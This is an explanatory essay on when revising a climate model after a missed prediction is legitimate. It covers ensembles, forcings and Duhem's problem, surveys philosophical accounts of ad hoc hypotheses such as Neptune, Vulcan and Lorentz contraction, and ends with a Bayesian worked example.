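# Ad hoc explanations for missed climate predictions: when revising a climate model is legitimate

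## How climate models make predictions, and why a miss does not identify its cause

Climate models are computer programs that calculate how temperature, wind, rainfall and ocean currents change when something disturbs the balance between the energy Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. Scientists use them to explain past changes in climate and to estimate what further greenhouse gas emissions would do. When a prediction has missed, scientists have often attributed the miss to something the calculation left out or got wrong, such as particles from a volcanic eruption or a change in air pollution. Such an explanation may be a discovery about the climate, or it may only protect the model from evidence against it. Philosophers of science call a hypothesis ad hoc, roughly, when someone introduces it to save a theory from a failed prediction and it is defective as a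 reason for keeping the theory. Because of how climate models make predictions, a miss alone seldom shows whether the explanation is a discovery or only protects the model.

### What a model computes

The largest climate models divide the atmosphere, ocean and land into a three-dimensional grid of boxes. In *Climate Science* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Parker describes atmospheric boxes around 100 kilometres wide and a calculation that proceeds in many small time steps. At each step, the computer solves equations from the physics of fluids and heat to find how temperature, pressure and wind in each box will change over the next few minutes or hours, given the conditions in that box and its neighbours. It then updates every box and repeats the calculation. A simulated century takes weeks or months on a supercomputer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy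 of Climate Science*.

Clouds are much smaller than a box, so the equations cannot represent each one. Modellers instead write a formula that gives the clouds' net effect from the box's average temperature, humidity and so on. Theory does not determine all the numbers in such formulas, and modellers adjust some of them until the output fits observations, which is called tuning.

Besides its equations, a run needs a starting state and a real or assumed history of the outside influences on the climate. Modellers often produce the starting state by running the model under chosen conditions until air, ocean and ice come into balance with one another, rather than using the measured state of the world on a given day. The output is an artificial weather history with a value for each variable in each box. Researchers use it to compute statistics such as each year's average global surface temperature.

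### Forcing, response and internal variability

Climate scientists call an outside influence on the climate a forcing. They measure it in watts per square metre, as the change it makes in the planet's energy balance before the surface has warmed or cooled. Forcings include greenhouse gases, the sun's output, volcanic eruptions and aerosols, which are small airborne particles that mostly cool the climate by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. The response is the resulting change in temperature and other quantities. Which influences count as outside is partly a convention. Modellers usually treat human emissions as outside the climate system because that is easier, and they sometimes prescribe the growth and retreat of ice sheets as an input and sometimes calculate it.

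The climate also fluctuates without any change in forcing, and these fluctuations are called internal variability. The best-known example is the El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO), an irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific that shifts global temperature from year to year.

For slow, steady changes a short formula links forcing and response:

ΔT ≈ TCR × ΔF / F₂ₓ

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF the change in forcing, and F₂ₓ the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. TCR, the transient climate response, is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year for 70 years. The formula assumes that the ratio of ocean heat uptake to warming is the same as in that idealised experiment. This is roughly true over recent decades, but not in the years after a large volcanic eruption.

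Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) estimate the values used in the formula in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter in an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. They put the transient climate response at 1.8 °C, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.93 watts per square metre, and the forcing from all human activities between 1750 and 2019 at 2.72 watts per square metre. The formula gives 1.8 × 2.72 / 3.93, or about 1.25 °C of warming. Their fuller calculation, constrained by the observed warming of the surface and the ocean, gave 1.29 °C. Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put human-induced warming at 1.37 °C for 2025, counting from 1850–1900 instead of 1750.

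The best estimates of both the forcing and the response are quite uncertain. The 2021 chapter gives a range of 1.96 to 3.48 watts per square metre for human forcing, and most of that uncertainty comes from aerosols. With the response held at 1.8 °C, the calculated warming ranges from 0.90 to 1.59 °C. With the forcing held at 2.72 watts per square metre, the chapter's very likely range for the transient climate response, 1.2 to 2.4 °C, gives warming of 0.83 to 1.66 °C. Error in a model's inputs can therefore matter about as much as error in how strongly the model responds to them.

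### Projections and forecasts

Most long-range results from climate models are projections rather than predictions, because nobody knows in advance what people will emit or which volcanoes will erupt. The IPCC's glossary, *Annex VII* (2021), distinguishes the two. A climate prediction is an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state. A projection is the simulated response to a scenario of emissions or concentrations, and the scenario may never come about.

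A projection is a conditional statement about how much the temperature will rise if particular forcings occur. Suppose the forcings turn out lower than assumed, and the warming is lower too. Comparing the projected and observed warming then does not test the statement, because its condition was not met. Anyone who relied on the number as a forecast was still misled, and a modeller who gives this explanation needs some evidence for it from measurements of the forcings themselves. Most projections also aren't designed to predict which years will have an El Niño, since they do not start from the observed state of the ocean.

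### Why one climate belongs beside many runs

Because of internal variability, modellers seldom rely on a single run. They make an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in starting state, in the settings of uncertain quantities or in the model itself. The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run agreed experiments with shared inputs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts 89 model versions from 35 groups in the project's sixth round, CMIP6, as of 2020.

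Observed warming can differ from the average of a model's runs (the ensemble mean) even when the model is perfect. Suppose a perfect model's forced warming over some period is R, the true value. Each run gives R plus a fluctuation of typical size σ, which differs from run to run because the El Niños fall in different years. Averaging N independent runs shrinks the fluctuation to σ/√N, so with 30 runs less than a fifth of it remains. The real climate has run only once, so its warming is R plus one fluctuation of full size. The gap between the observed warming and the ensemble mean therefore has a typical size of σ√(1 + 1/N), slightly more than σ.

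Even a model that represented every process perfectly would not match the record year by year, because small differences in the starting state grow. A better test is whether the observed climate could plausibly be another run of the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* says that differences between simulation and record should be no larger than internal variability would produce.

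This standard can also be too lenient. In an ensemble of many models, the spread reflects disagreement about the response as well as internal variability, so the more the models disagree, the easier it is for the observations to fall within the range. A model that warms far too much may then go unchallenged because it helped widen that range. The models are also not independent. Many share code or ancestry, and Parker reports estimates that the effective number in a CMIP ensemble may be only a dozen or so. They share inputs too, so a mistake in the agreed forcings can affect every model at once, and agreement among the models would not reveal it. Even σ is open to dispute, because researchers estimate internal variability largely from the models, which differ appreciably in the amount they produce.

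### Duhem's problem

Even if the observations fall outside any reasonable range, it does not follow that the model is wrong about greenhouse gases. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained why. A scientific hypothesis hardly ever yields a prediction without further assumptions, so when a prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of those assumptions could be wrong.

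Let the core claim H be that the model's response to greenhouse gases is about right. To get from H to a temperature that a thermometer network ought to record, a scientist needs auxiliary hypotheses. A₁ might state that the forcings entered were correct, A₂ that internal variability stayed within its estimated size, A₃ that the computer solved the equations accurately enough, and A₄ that the temperature record is sound. The prediction O follows from all of them together:

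H and A₁ and A₂ and A₃ and A₄ imply O.

If O turns out false, at least one of the five must be false, but not necessarily H.

Suppose the world had warmed by only 1.0 °C over the period for which the best estimates give 1.25 °C, and ignore internal variability. Using the earlier formula, one scientist could keep the transient climate response at 1.8 °C and infer that the forcing was 2.18 watts per square metre instead of 2.72. Another could keep the forcing at 2.72 and infer a response of about 1.45 °C. Both inferred values lie within the ranges in the 2021 chapter, and both fit the imagined observation exactly. But the first scientist would still predict as much warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as before, while the second would predict a fifth less.

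People who reject the mainstream account of global warming can also use Duhem's point. Parker describes simulations in which researchers let only the sun, volcanoes and internal variability act on the climate. The simulations do not come close to reproducing the warming since the late nineteenth century, and scientists take this as grounds to reject the hypothesis that natural causes were mainly responsible. Some defenders of that hypothesis have answered that the models omit the effect of galactic cosmic rays, which the sun's activity modulates and which can affect cloud formation. Climate models do not normally include this mechanism, so the simulations alone cannot exclude it. Laboratory and observational studies have supplied the evidence needed to do so, and the IPCC now considers the contribution of cosmic rays negligible. Parker's general rule is that a failed simulation gives grounds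 for doubting the hypothesis to the extent that scientists have good reason to think other causes of the failure unlikely. Those reasons must come from evidence other than the failure itself.

### Where the fault may lie

In the RealClimate blog article *On mismatches between models and observations*, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2013) sorted the possible causes of a mismatch into three categories: the observations may be wrong, the models may be wrong, or the comparison between them may be flawed. More than one can be true at once.

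Observational errors can come from data processing as well as from faulty instruments. Researchers build most of the "observations" in such comparisons from large amounts of raw data, using statistical assumptions to fill gaps and remove influences unrelated to climate. One of Schmidt's examples is a reconstruction of ocean temperatures in the last ice age, which had problems because some conditions of that time have no modern counterpart.

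He mentioned the "double ITCZ" as a model error, a persistent bias in which models simulate a second band of heavy tropical rain. Nobody doubted that the models were at fault, but it was still hard to trace the fault to a particular concept or line of code, because simulated rainfall depends on many parts of the model at once.

A comparison between a model and observations can be flawed even if both are nearly perfect. Satellites cannot detect low clouds that lie beneath higher ones, so a modeller who compares a satellite's count of low clouds with all the low clouds in the model will find a discrepancy that doesn't indicate an error in either. Comparisons of global temperature can have the same problem. Thermometer datasets combine air temperature over land with water temperature at sea, and some leave gaps where measurements are lacking, while a model supplies air temperature everywhere.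 One estimate of the transient climate response from the historical record was 25 percent below the models' value of around 1.8 °C. *Reconciled climate response estimates from climate models and the energy budget* repeated the calculation, treating the model temperatures in the same way as the measured ones, and found that the two agreed.

Schmidt had classed wrong forcings and wrong starting states as model errors. In the comments below the article, the climate scientist Tim Osborn proposed removing them from that category. Osborn pointed out that researchers compare the record with a simulation, which consists of a model and its inputs. If the aerosol history is wrong, the simulation fails, but this is not an error in the model. Schmidt agreed that the distinction would be a good one. It matters in disputes over missed predictions because blaming a miss on an omitted volcanic eruption is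 a claim about the inputs and doesn't challenge the model's response to greenhouse gases.

Osborn also separated the components because every model is wrong if examined closely enough, which makes it more useful to ask how wrong a model is than whether it is right. Schmidt and Sherwood (2015), in *A practical philosophy of complex climate modelling*, likewise hold that the best test of a model's usefulness is its skill compared with more naive predictions. By that test, a miss is little reason to doubt a model's usefulness if every simpler method missed by more.

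Philosophers disagree about how far this sorting is possible in practice. Lenhard and Winsberg have argued that it is often close to impossible for complex climate models, because modellers adjust the parts to fit one another and add unprincipled fixes that make the whole work better. Good or bad performance can then seldom be traced to one part. Others, including O'Loughlin, reply with cases in which scientists did find the source of an error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. These cases show that the sorting can succeed, but not that it will for a particular miss. Schmidt thought in 2013 that causes of all three kinds were probably behind the gap that had opened between the average of the models and measured global temperature.

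### Feynman's rule and the fast neutrinos

Schmidt argued that disagreement with experiment shows a theory is wrong only in the purest of circumstances, and he doubted whether a clean example existed. He was objecting to the simpler view of the physicist Richard Feynman, who told students to compare the result of a computation with nature: "If it disagrees with experiment it is wrong." Schmidt cited a recent counterexample. In 2011 physicists in the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, had travelled from CERN near Geneva to a detector in Italy slightly faster than light, which special relativity forbids. By Feynman's rule relativity was wrong, but few physicists drew that conclusion, and the team later found a faulty fibre-optic connection in its timing equipment.

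A reader objected under the article that Feynman had obviously meant correct observations. Schmidt answered that no experiment is so pure that it involves no further hypotheses. Schmidt had the better argument. The reader's amendment makes the rule true, but "the observation is correct" is itself an auxiliary hypothesis, which someone has to establish before applying the rule. Another reader complained that anyone who invokes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who extended Duhem's argument, must accept Quine's whole picture of knowledge. But the argument requires only that the prediction had more than one premise.

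But the comparison with the neutrino experiment is too favorable to climate models. Relativity had passed a century of tests, while a model's treatment of aerosols or clouds has no comparable record. The physicists also checked their apparatus for a fault instead of just assuming there was one, and they found a bad connection that anyone with access to the equipment could inspect. When a climate projection misses, one scientist may blame the aerosol data, another the thermometers and a third the model's clouds, and each can restore agreement with the same observations. What, then, makes one revision better than another?

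## What philosophers mean by an ad hoc hypothesis

Critics usually call a bad revision ad hoc, a Latin phrase meaning "to this". An ad hoc committee is just one with a single task, but calling a hypothesis ad hoc is normally a criticism. Philosophers of science disagree about what is wrong with the hypotheses that deserve it. Some say that nobody can test them, some that they lack evidence, and others that nothing else in science gives a reason to believe them. At least one philosopher thinks the complaint is mostly a matter of taste. Explaining a missed prediction by an omitted forcing may therefore be acceptable by one of these standards and not by another.

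### Four test cases

Astronomers first proposed Neptune to save Newton's laws from a failed prediction. By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path those laws predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, working independently, kept the laws and dropped the assumption that Uranus was the outermost planet. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found it.

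Mercury also strayed from its predicted path. Le Verrier proposed the same kind of explanation, a mass between Mercury and the sun that became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan but never found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's motion without it.

The contraction hypothesis dates from a time when physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect Earth's motion through the ether by splitting a beam of light and sending the halves out and back along two perpendicular arms. According to the ether theory, the half that travelled along the direction of Earth's motion should have returned after the other half, but it did not. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion, just enough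 to cancel the delay.

The English naturalist Philip Gosse believed the biblical account of creation, but fossils seemed to show that Earth was far older than that account allowed. In 1857 he answered that God had created the rocks with the fossils already in them.

### Motive and defect

All four hypotheses were proposed to save a theory from contrary evidence. If that alone made a hypothesis bad, the Neptune hypothesis would be as bad as Gosse's explanation of fossils. Samuel Schindler (2018), in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, observes that the everyday idea of an ad hoc hypothesis, one whose sole purpose is to save a theory, explains only why people use such hypotheses. A philosophical account also has to explain why they should avoid them. John Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, sees nothing wrong with devising a hypothesis specifically to solve a problem,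 and he calls the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc only in this harmless sense.

Sarah Scott's *Moving Too Fast* (2011) describes two scientists who share the same theory, background and evidence, and who propose the same hypothesis to deal with an awkward result. One has noticed that the hypothesis predicts other phenomena, while the other knows that the president likes the theory and will fund any project that saves it. If motive determined whether a hypothesis was ad hoc, the same hypothesis would be both ad hoc and not ad hoc. Scott concludes that the charge of being ad hoc concerns whether the scientists followed a sound procedure, whatever their motives.

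A scientist's motive can still be a reason to examine a hypothesis more closely. The philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out that a scientist who already knows the result has an incentive to force the theory to fit it. But that incentive shows only that the hypothesis may be flawed, and a critic still has to find the flaw.

### Popper and testability

Karl Popper, the best-known defender of the view that scientific theories must be open to refutation, accepted that logic does not forbid saving a theory by changing an auxiliary hypothesis, so he proposed a rule of method. Under this rule, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a scientist may make such a change if it aims at new predictions that observation could refute. For Popper, an ad hoc hypothesis explains the awkward result but offers no other way to test it. He thought that adding one made the whole theory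 harder to refute, because a result that would have counted against the theory no longer did.

Neptune passes this test because the revised theory predicted a new planet with a rough mass and orbit. Vulcan passes too, since astronomers could look for it. Popper's example of a failure was the contraction hypothesis, but in 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that it could be tested as well.

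Let L₁ be the length of the arm along Earth's motion, L₂ the length of the other arm, v Earth's speed through the ether and c the speed of light. Without contraction, the ether theory gives these times for the two round trips:

t₁ = (2L₁/c) / (1 − v²/c²) and t₂ = (2L₂/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

If the arm along the motion shrinks by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), the difference between the times becomes:

t₁ − t₂ = 2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

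The difference is zero at any speed when the arms are equal, which agrees with Michelson and Morley's result, but when they are unequal it is not zero and changes with v. Earth's speed through the ether should vary as the planet rotates and circles the sun. In the early 1930s Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for the resulting change in the difference, using an apparatus with arms of different lengths, and did not find it. The contraction hypothesis therefore had a testable consequence of its own, which turned out to be false.

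Popper conceded the point but still held that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special relativity. *Independent Testability* (1980) disputes Grünbaum's claim that the two experiments were different enough. It argues that with real instruments the later experiment could not test the ether theory without contraction, and that under idealised conditions the later experiment becomes a version of the earlier one. Even if Grünbaum's example fails, testability does not seem to have been what troubled physicists. Lorentz himself thought the hypothesis somewhat artificial, and the historian Gerald Holton found that nobody treated its further predictions as decisive tests.

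It is also easy to make a bad hypothesis testable. In *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, Ioannis Votsis takes the hypothesis that Zeus exists and lights up the sky with thunderbolts when he is angry. He then adds the statement that falling objects near Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.81 metres per second squared. The combination has testable content well beyond lightning, but it explains lightning no better than the original hypothesis.

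Popper also needed to define when one theory has more content than another. A natural definition is that the new theory must imply everything the old one did, and something more. Grünbaum showed in 1976 that a revision cannot meet this definition if it replaces an assumption with one that contradicts it. Before the revision, astronomers' assumptions implied that there were seven planets, and afterwards they did not. A climate modeller who replaces one history of aerosols with another faces the same problem. Both simulations give a temperature for every grid box and every year, and neither has more content in any obvious sense. Worrall accepts Grünbaum's criticism but thinks a better definition could preserve Popper's idea. He adds that some of the new predictions should also turn out to be correct.

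### Independent support

That addition leads to the most popular account among philosophers, on which a hypothesis is ad hoc if the only evidence for it is the result that prompted it. Schindler lists Elie Zahar, Jarrett Leplin and Worrall among those who have held a version of this view.

Zahar (1973) called a theory ad hoc if it has no novel consequences compared with its predecessor, and ad hoc in a second sense if observation has confirmed none of its novel predictions. He counted a consequence as novel if the scientists who built the theory were not trying to explain it. Votsis objects that two people could arrive at the same theory, one aiming to explain a certain result and the other not, which would make the theory both ad hoc and not ad hoc. The objection resembles Scott's, because Zahar's definition again depends on the scientists' aims. It is also relevant to the separate dispute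 over whether successful predictions count for more than successful fits.

Leplin's definition (1975) is the most detailed. Friederich, Harlander and Karaca, in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc-hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism*, set out its five conditions. A hypothesis H that someone adds to a theory T because of a result E is ad hoc only if:

- E conflicts with T alone but not with T and H together.
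- E is evidence for H, but no other available result is. H also has no other use within the subject of T and no independent theoretical support.
- There are not sufficient grounds for holding that H is true, or for holding that it is false.
- H is consistent with accepted theory and with the essential claims of T.
- T has other problems that appear to be connected with E, and solving any of them properly would require something more fundamental than T.

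Oddly, the condition about insufficient grounds means that once astronomers had good reason to think Vulcan did not exist, the hypothesis was no longer ad hoc in Leplin's sense, but simply false. Schindler objects to the last condition because it means that a theory with only one problem could never receive an ad hoc repair. It does seem too strong as a necessary condition, but meeting it is a useful warning sign. If a climate model is wrong about warming, rainfall and ocean heat, adding an omitted forcing that corrects only the warming probably leaves a deeper fault in place.

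Neptune is the main point of disagreement. Until an astronomer saw the planet, the only empirical evidence for it was the orbit of Uranus. Anyone who requires independent evidence must say that the hypothesis that the planet existed was ad hoc until then. Grünbaum accepted that a hypothesis could be ad hoc at one time and not at another. Leplin himself later pointed out that there is no evidence that astronomers of the 1840s regarded the Neptune hypothesis as ad hoc. Schindler goes further and holds that it never was.

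Jeroen Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, gives an example from present-day astronomy. A galaxy's speed explains why its light is shifted towards the red, although astronomers have little evidence of the speed apart from the shift. Some hypotheses seem to have plenty of support but are still ad hoc. A parapsychologist who says that sceptical observers disturb psychic powers can point to many failed demonstrations. Gosse's hypothesis, if it covers all fossils, gains another apparent confirmation with each fossil found.

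Schindler, who uses the Gosse example, admits that a defender of independent support could require evidence of a different kind. That seems the right reply, and it makes the example less damaging than it looks, because another fossil is just more of what Gosse set out to explain. Similarly, if scientists proposed a missing cooling influence because of a run of low temperatures, independent evidence for it could come from measurements of particles in the air, but not from further months of low temperatures.

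The Higgs mechanism shows that even good independent evidence for a hypothesis may leave part of it unexplained. The mechanism is the part of the standard theory of particle physics that accounts for the masses of elementary particles, and many physicists called it ad hoc. One complaint was that it requires a long list of numbers that physicists have to take from experiments because the theory does not supply them. In 2012 physicists at CERN announced that they had found a particle matching the one the mechanism predicted. Friederich and colleagues hold that this removed the most important reason for calling the mechanism ad hoc. Schindler answers that the discovery did not address the other complaints, so the mechanism is still ad hoc. They disagree partly about the word, but the distinction between showing that something exists and explaining its size also matters for forcings.

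### Lakatos and the record of a research programme

Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos thought that philosophers should judge a series of revisions as a whole. He described science as a competition between research programmes, each with a core of basic assumptions and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that its supporters adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if its supporters keep adding hypotheses that lead to no successful new predictions.

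Within this scheme, Lakatos distinguished three ways a hypothesis can be ad hoc. It may make no new predictions, it may make new predictions that observation does not confirm, or it may have no place in the programme's plan for developing its theory, which he called the positive heuristic. The Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc in any of these senses once the planet was observed in 1846. The Vulcan hypothesis was ad hoc in the second sense because its new prediction failed, although it fitted the Newtonian plan of explaining irregular orbits by the pull of further masses. Gosse's hypothesis was ad hoc in the first sense because it made no new prediction that could have failed.

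Smid denies that "ad hoc" has several senses, partly because it would sound contradictory to say that Lorentz's hypothesis both was and was not ad hoc. Smid may be right about the word, but a hypothesis can still have one of Lakatos's three faults without the others.

His attention to the whole series is useful for climate models. One omitted eruption is little evidence against a model, but a new omission after every miss, always of the size needed to explain it, would be considerable evidence. A single revision can also be bad, however. Scott's example is Franciscus Linus, who in the seventeenth century denied that a vacuum could exist. When others showed him the empty space above the mercury in a glass tube, he proposed that an invisible material filled the space and held the mercury up. He made only one such revision, and it still seems plainly ad hoc.

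### Reasons from theory and background knowledge

On Schindler's account, Linus lacked a reason from elsewhere in science to believe his hypothesis. Suppose someone introduces a hypothesis H to save a theory T from a result E. Schindler calls H ad hoc if E is evidence for H but neither T nor the accepted background theories give good reason to believe H rather than its denial. If H states a particular value for some quantity, there must be good reason to believe that value rather than another. The theory that supplies the reason must have empirical support of its own, because otherwise anyone could invent a theory for the purpose.

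He illustrates this with ancient astronomy. Venus never appears more than about 47 degrees from the sun. In Ptolemy's system, with Earth at the centre, astronomers produced this limit by fixing the centre of Venus's smaller circle on the line between Earth and the sun, although nothing else in the system required it. In Copernicus's system, the limit follows from Venus's orbit being inside Earth's.

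The history of the contraction hypothesis gives Schindler some support. Lorentz tried to justify the hypothesis by suggesting that molecular forces travel through the ether as electric forces do, so that motion through the ether would alter these forces and therefore the shape of a solid body. In 1915 he wrote to Einstein that the hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this more. But he had admitted in 1895 that there was no reason to assume molecular forces behaved this way. Schindler concludes that Lorentz was looking for the right kind of support but did not find enough of it.

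The test cases come out differently under the main accounts:

| Hypothesis | Does it have new testable consequences? | Is there independent evidence? | Do theory or background knowledge give a reason to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Yes | None until the sighting in 1846 | Yes |
| Vulcan | Yes | No, the searches failed | Yes, by the same reasoning as for Neptune |
| Contraction | Yes, with unequal arms | No, Kennedy and Thorndike's result went against it | Only an analogy with electric forces |
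| Gosse's fossils | None that could count against it | Only more fossils | No |

Vulcan shows that a hypothesis can be respectable when proposed and still be false. So showing that an appeal to an omitted forcing is not ad hoc would not establish that the forcing was real.

Schindler's verdict on Neptune has a weakness because it relies partly on the evidence that the hypothesis was meant to explain. He says that Newtonian mechanics gave good reason to believe in another planet, given the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. If those irregularities can help supply the reason, then a trusted climate model that ran too warm would give good reason to believe in some missing cooling influence, and hardly any omitted forcing would be ad hoc. But astronomers also had background knowledge that supported the hypothesis. Planets were a familiar kind of object, William Herschel had discovered Uranus as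 recently as 1781, and no accepted theory ruled out another planet beyond it. Background knowledge supports volcanic particles in a similar way, but not a cooling influence that nobody can identify.

Under Scott's definition, scientists act ad hoc when they accept a hypothesis that their core theory, the remaining auxiliary hypotheses and the evidence together neither imply nor make highly probable. Linus could have supposed instead that the glass had tiny holes, that some gases pass through glass, or that mercury gives off vapour. He had no grounds for accepting one of these explanations over the others. He could have tested his idea, or kept it as a possibility while admitting that the result was a problem for his theory. A climate scientist can likewise propose an omitted forcing as something to investigate, without yet counting the miss as explained.

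### Is the word worth keeping?

Christopher Hunt, in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2012), reviewed the attempts to define "ad hoc hypothesis" and concluded that the term is unhelpful and that there are "only hypotheses—full stop". He thinks scientists apply the term according to their individual aesthetic sense. He also argues that it becomes meaningless if later data can make an ad hoc hypothesis no longer ad hoc.

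The argument from later data is weak, because a hypothesis can lack support one year and gain it the next without making the word "unsupported" meaningless. On the question of taste, Friederich and colleagues reply that physicists who called the Higgs mechanism ad hoc gave reasons, such as the unexplained numbers, that rest on established principles of their field. Schindler adds that scientists who disagree may be mistaken. He also argues that if nothing were wrong with ad hoc hypotheses, anyone could patch up any theory at will. But Hunt could accept that last point and still drop the term "ad hoc", as long as he kept asking how good the evidence for each patch was.

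Votsis also sets aside the term "ad hoc", because people's intuitions about it conflict, and instead defines a defect he calls being "monstrous". A hypothesis is monstrous to the extent that its parts are unrelated, like the parts of Frankenstein's monster. Two parts A and B are disjointed if every non-trivial consequence α of A and β of B meets two conditions. First, P(α | β) = P(α), so learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Second, α and β together yield no basic consequence that neither yields alone. Evidence for one part then does not support the other. For example, lightning supports the claim that the sky sometimes lights up, but not the claim that Zeus exists.

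Under this definition, a lower forcing estimate adopted because it conveniently explains a missed prediction would not count as ad hoc. The claim that a model's response is about right and the claim that the forcing was lower than assumed together imply a particular temperature, which neither implies alone. They therefore count as connected, no matter how weak the evidence for the lower forcing is. Votsis also admits that his measure is impractical as it stands, because it depends on objective probabilities that scientists seldom know.

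Smid keeps the term "ad hoc" and applies it to a solution that either fails to explain how the problem arose or lacks a good explanation behind it, provided that it is reasonable to ask for these things. His example is the theory that all bread nourishes. In August 1951 at least five people died after eating bread in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit. Someone could save the theory by making an exception for that village's bread in that month, which would be true but would explain nothing. A better solution is that the bread contained ergot, which is poisonous. A climate modeller who merely excluded the years of a missed prediction from the comparison would be doing the same as making an exception for the village, while one who identified an eruption and described how its particles reflect sunlight would be giving an explanation like the one about ergot.

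But Smid's account does not settle whether the explanation is correct. Lorentz proposed an explanation for the Michelson-Morley result, and Le Verrier proposed one for Mercury's orbit. Even a fully detailed explanation based on an eruption can still need evidence that the eruption put enough particles into the air.

### What an omitted forcing would have to satisfy

In the imagined world that warmed by 1.0 °C instead of 1.25 °C, modellers who keep the response unchanged need a missing forcing of about −0.54 watts per square metre. They might attribute it to a haze of particles that the original calculation left out.

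Popper would want the haze to have consequences besides the lower temperature. Particles that reflect sunlight should make the planet look brighter to satellites and reduce the direct sunlight that reaches the ground. Zahar, Leplin and Worrall would also want evidence that at least one such consequence had occurred, which would show that the haze existed. Lakatos would also check whether the modellers' earlier revisions had led to successful predictions. Smid would require the modellers to explain how the haze cooled the planet and why it was missing from the calculation. Hunt would let them ignore the label "ad hoc", but they would still need evidence.

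None of this determines the size of the forcing. Scott would accept the haze as the explanation only if the evidence made it highly probable, but an error in the model's response could also produce the shortfall in warming. Under Schindler's definition, the modellers need a good reason for the particular value they enter. Knowing that such particles cool the climate gives them a reason to expect a negative number, but not to choose −0.54 over −0.2. To justify a specific value, they would need to estimate the forcing from the amount of haze and the physics of its particles, without using the temperature they are trying to explain.

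## How a failed prediction divides blame between a theory and its assumptions

Duhem's argument leaves a scientist free to blame any of the assumptions behind a failed prediction. But scientists usually trust some of those assumptions more than others, and probability theory can take that into account. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by Bayes's theorem:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

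P(h) is the prior, the probability a scientist gives to hypothesis h before seeing the data d. P(d | h) is the likelihood, how probable the data would be if h were true. P(d) is the average likelihood of h and all its rivals, weighted by their priors. The result, P(h | d), is the posterior. A hypothesis becomes more probable if it made the data more probable than its rivals did on average. Otherwise its probability falls or stays the same.

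### Newton's theory and the moon

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied Bayes's theorem to Duhem's problem in 1979, using an episode from astronomy. Observations showed the moon gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the observed rate from Newton's theory, which astronomers celebrated as a triumph. Adams later found a mathematical error in Laplace's work, and the corrected calculation no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and kept Newton's theory. They gave up the assumption that tidal friction and other influences on Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

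Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption about friction a prior of 0.6. He judged the observed result 50 times more probable if the assumption was false than if it was true and Newton's theory was false. With these numbers, the theory's probability falls only to 0.897, while the assumption's falls to 0.003. Mayo (1996) gives the full calculation in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*.

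Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, found that the theory's higher starting probability mattered much less to its survival than he had first supposed. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls to 0.56 and the assumption to 0.067. Newton's theory was safe because nearly all its serious rivals also failed to account for the moon's observed motion. Dorling estimated that only about 2 percent of the rivals' total probability belonged to theories that would produce such an effect, so the result gave astronomers little reason to switch to a rival.

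He contrasted this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Plausible rival theories predicted the rise that occurred, so the failure seriously damaged Marx's theory.

When a climate model predicts too much warming for several decades, its position is closer to that of Marx's theory than Newton's, because an obvious rival, a model with a weaker response to greenhouse gases, predicts slower warming. A sudden two-year dip in temperature is more like the moon's acceleration, because a weaker response to greenhouse gases would not produce it either.

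### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. As before, the core claim, h, is that the model's response is about right, and the auxiliary hypothesis, a, is that the forcings were about right. A scientist assigns a prior probability of 0.90 to h and 0.60 to a, and considers them independent, so learning about one alone would not change the probability of the other. The world then warms much less than the model projected. If h and a are both true, internal variability could still produce such a miss, but the probability is only 0.05. If at least one is false, the probability of the miss is 0.5.

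| Possibility | Prior | Probability of the miss | Prior × probability of the miss | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h true, a true | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.105 |
| h true, a false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.700 |
| h false, a true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.117 |
| h false, a false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.078 |

The products add up to 0.257, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. Adding the posteriors in the two rows where h is true shows that the probability of h has fallen from 0.90 to 0.81. The same calculation for a shows a fall from 0.60 to 0.22, so most of the blame goes to the assumption about the forcings.

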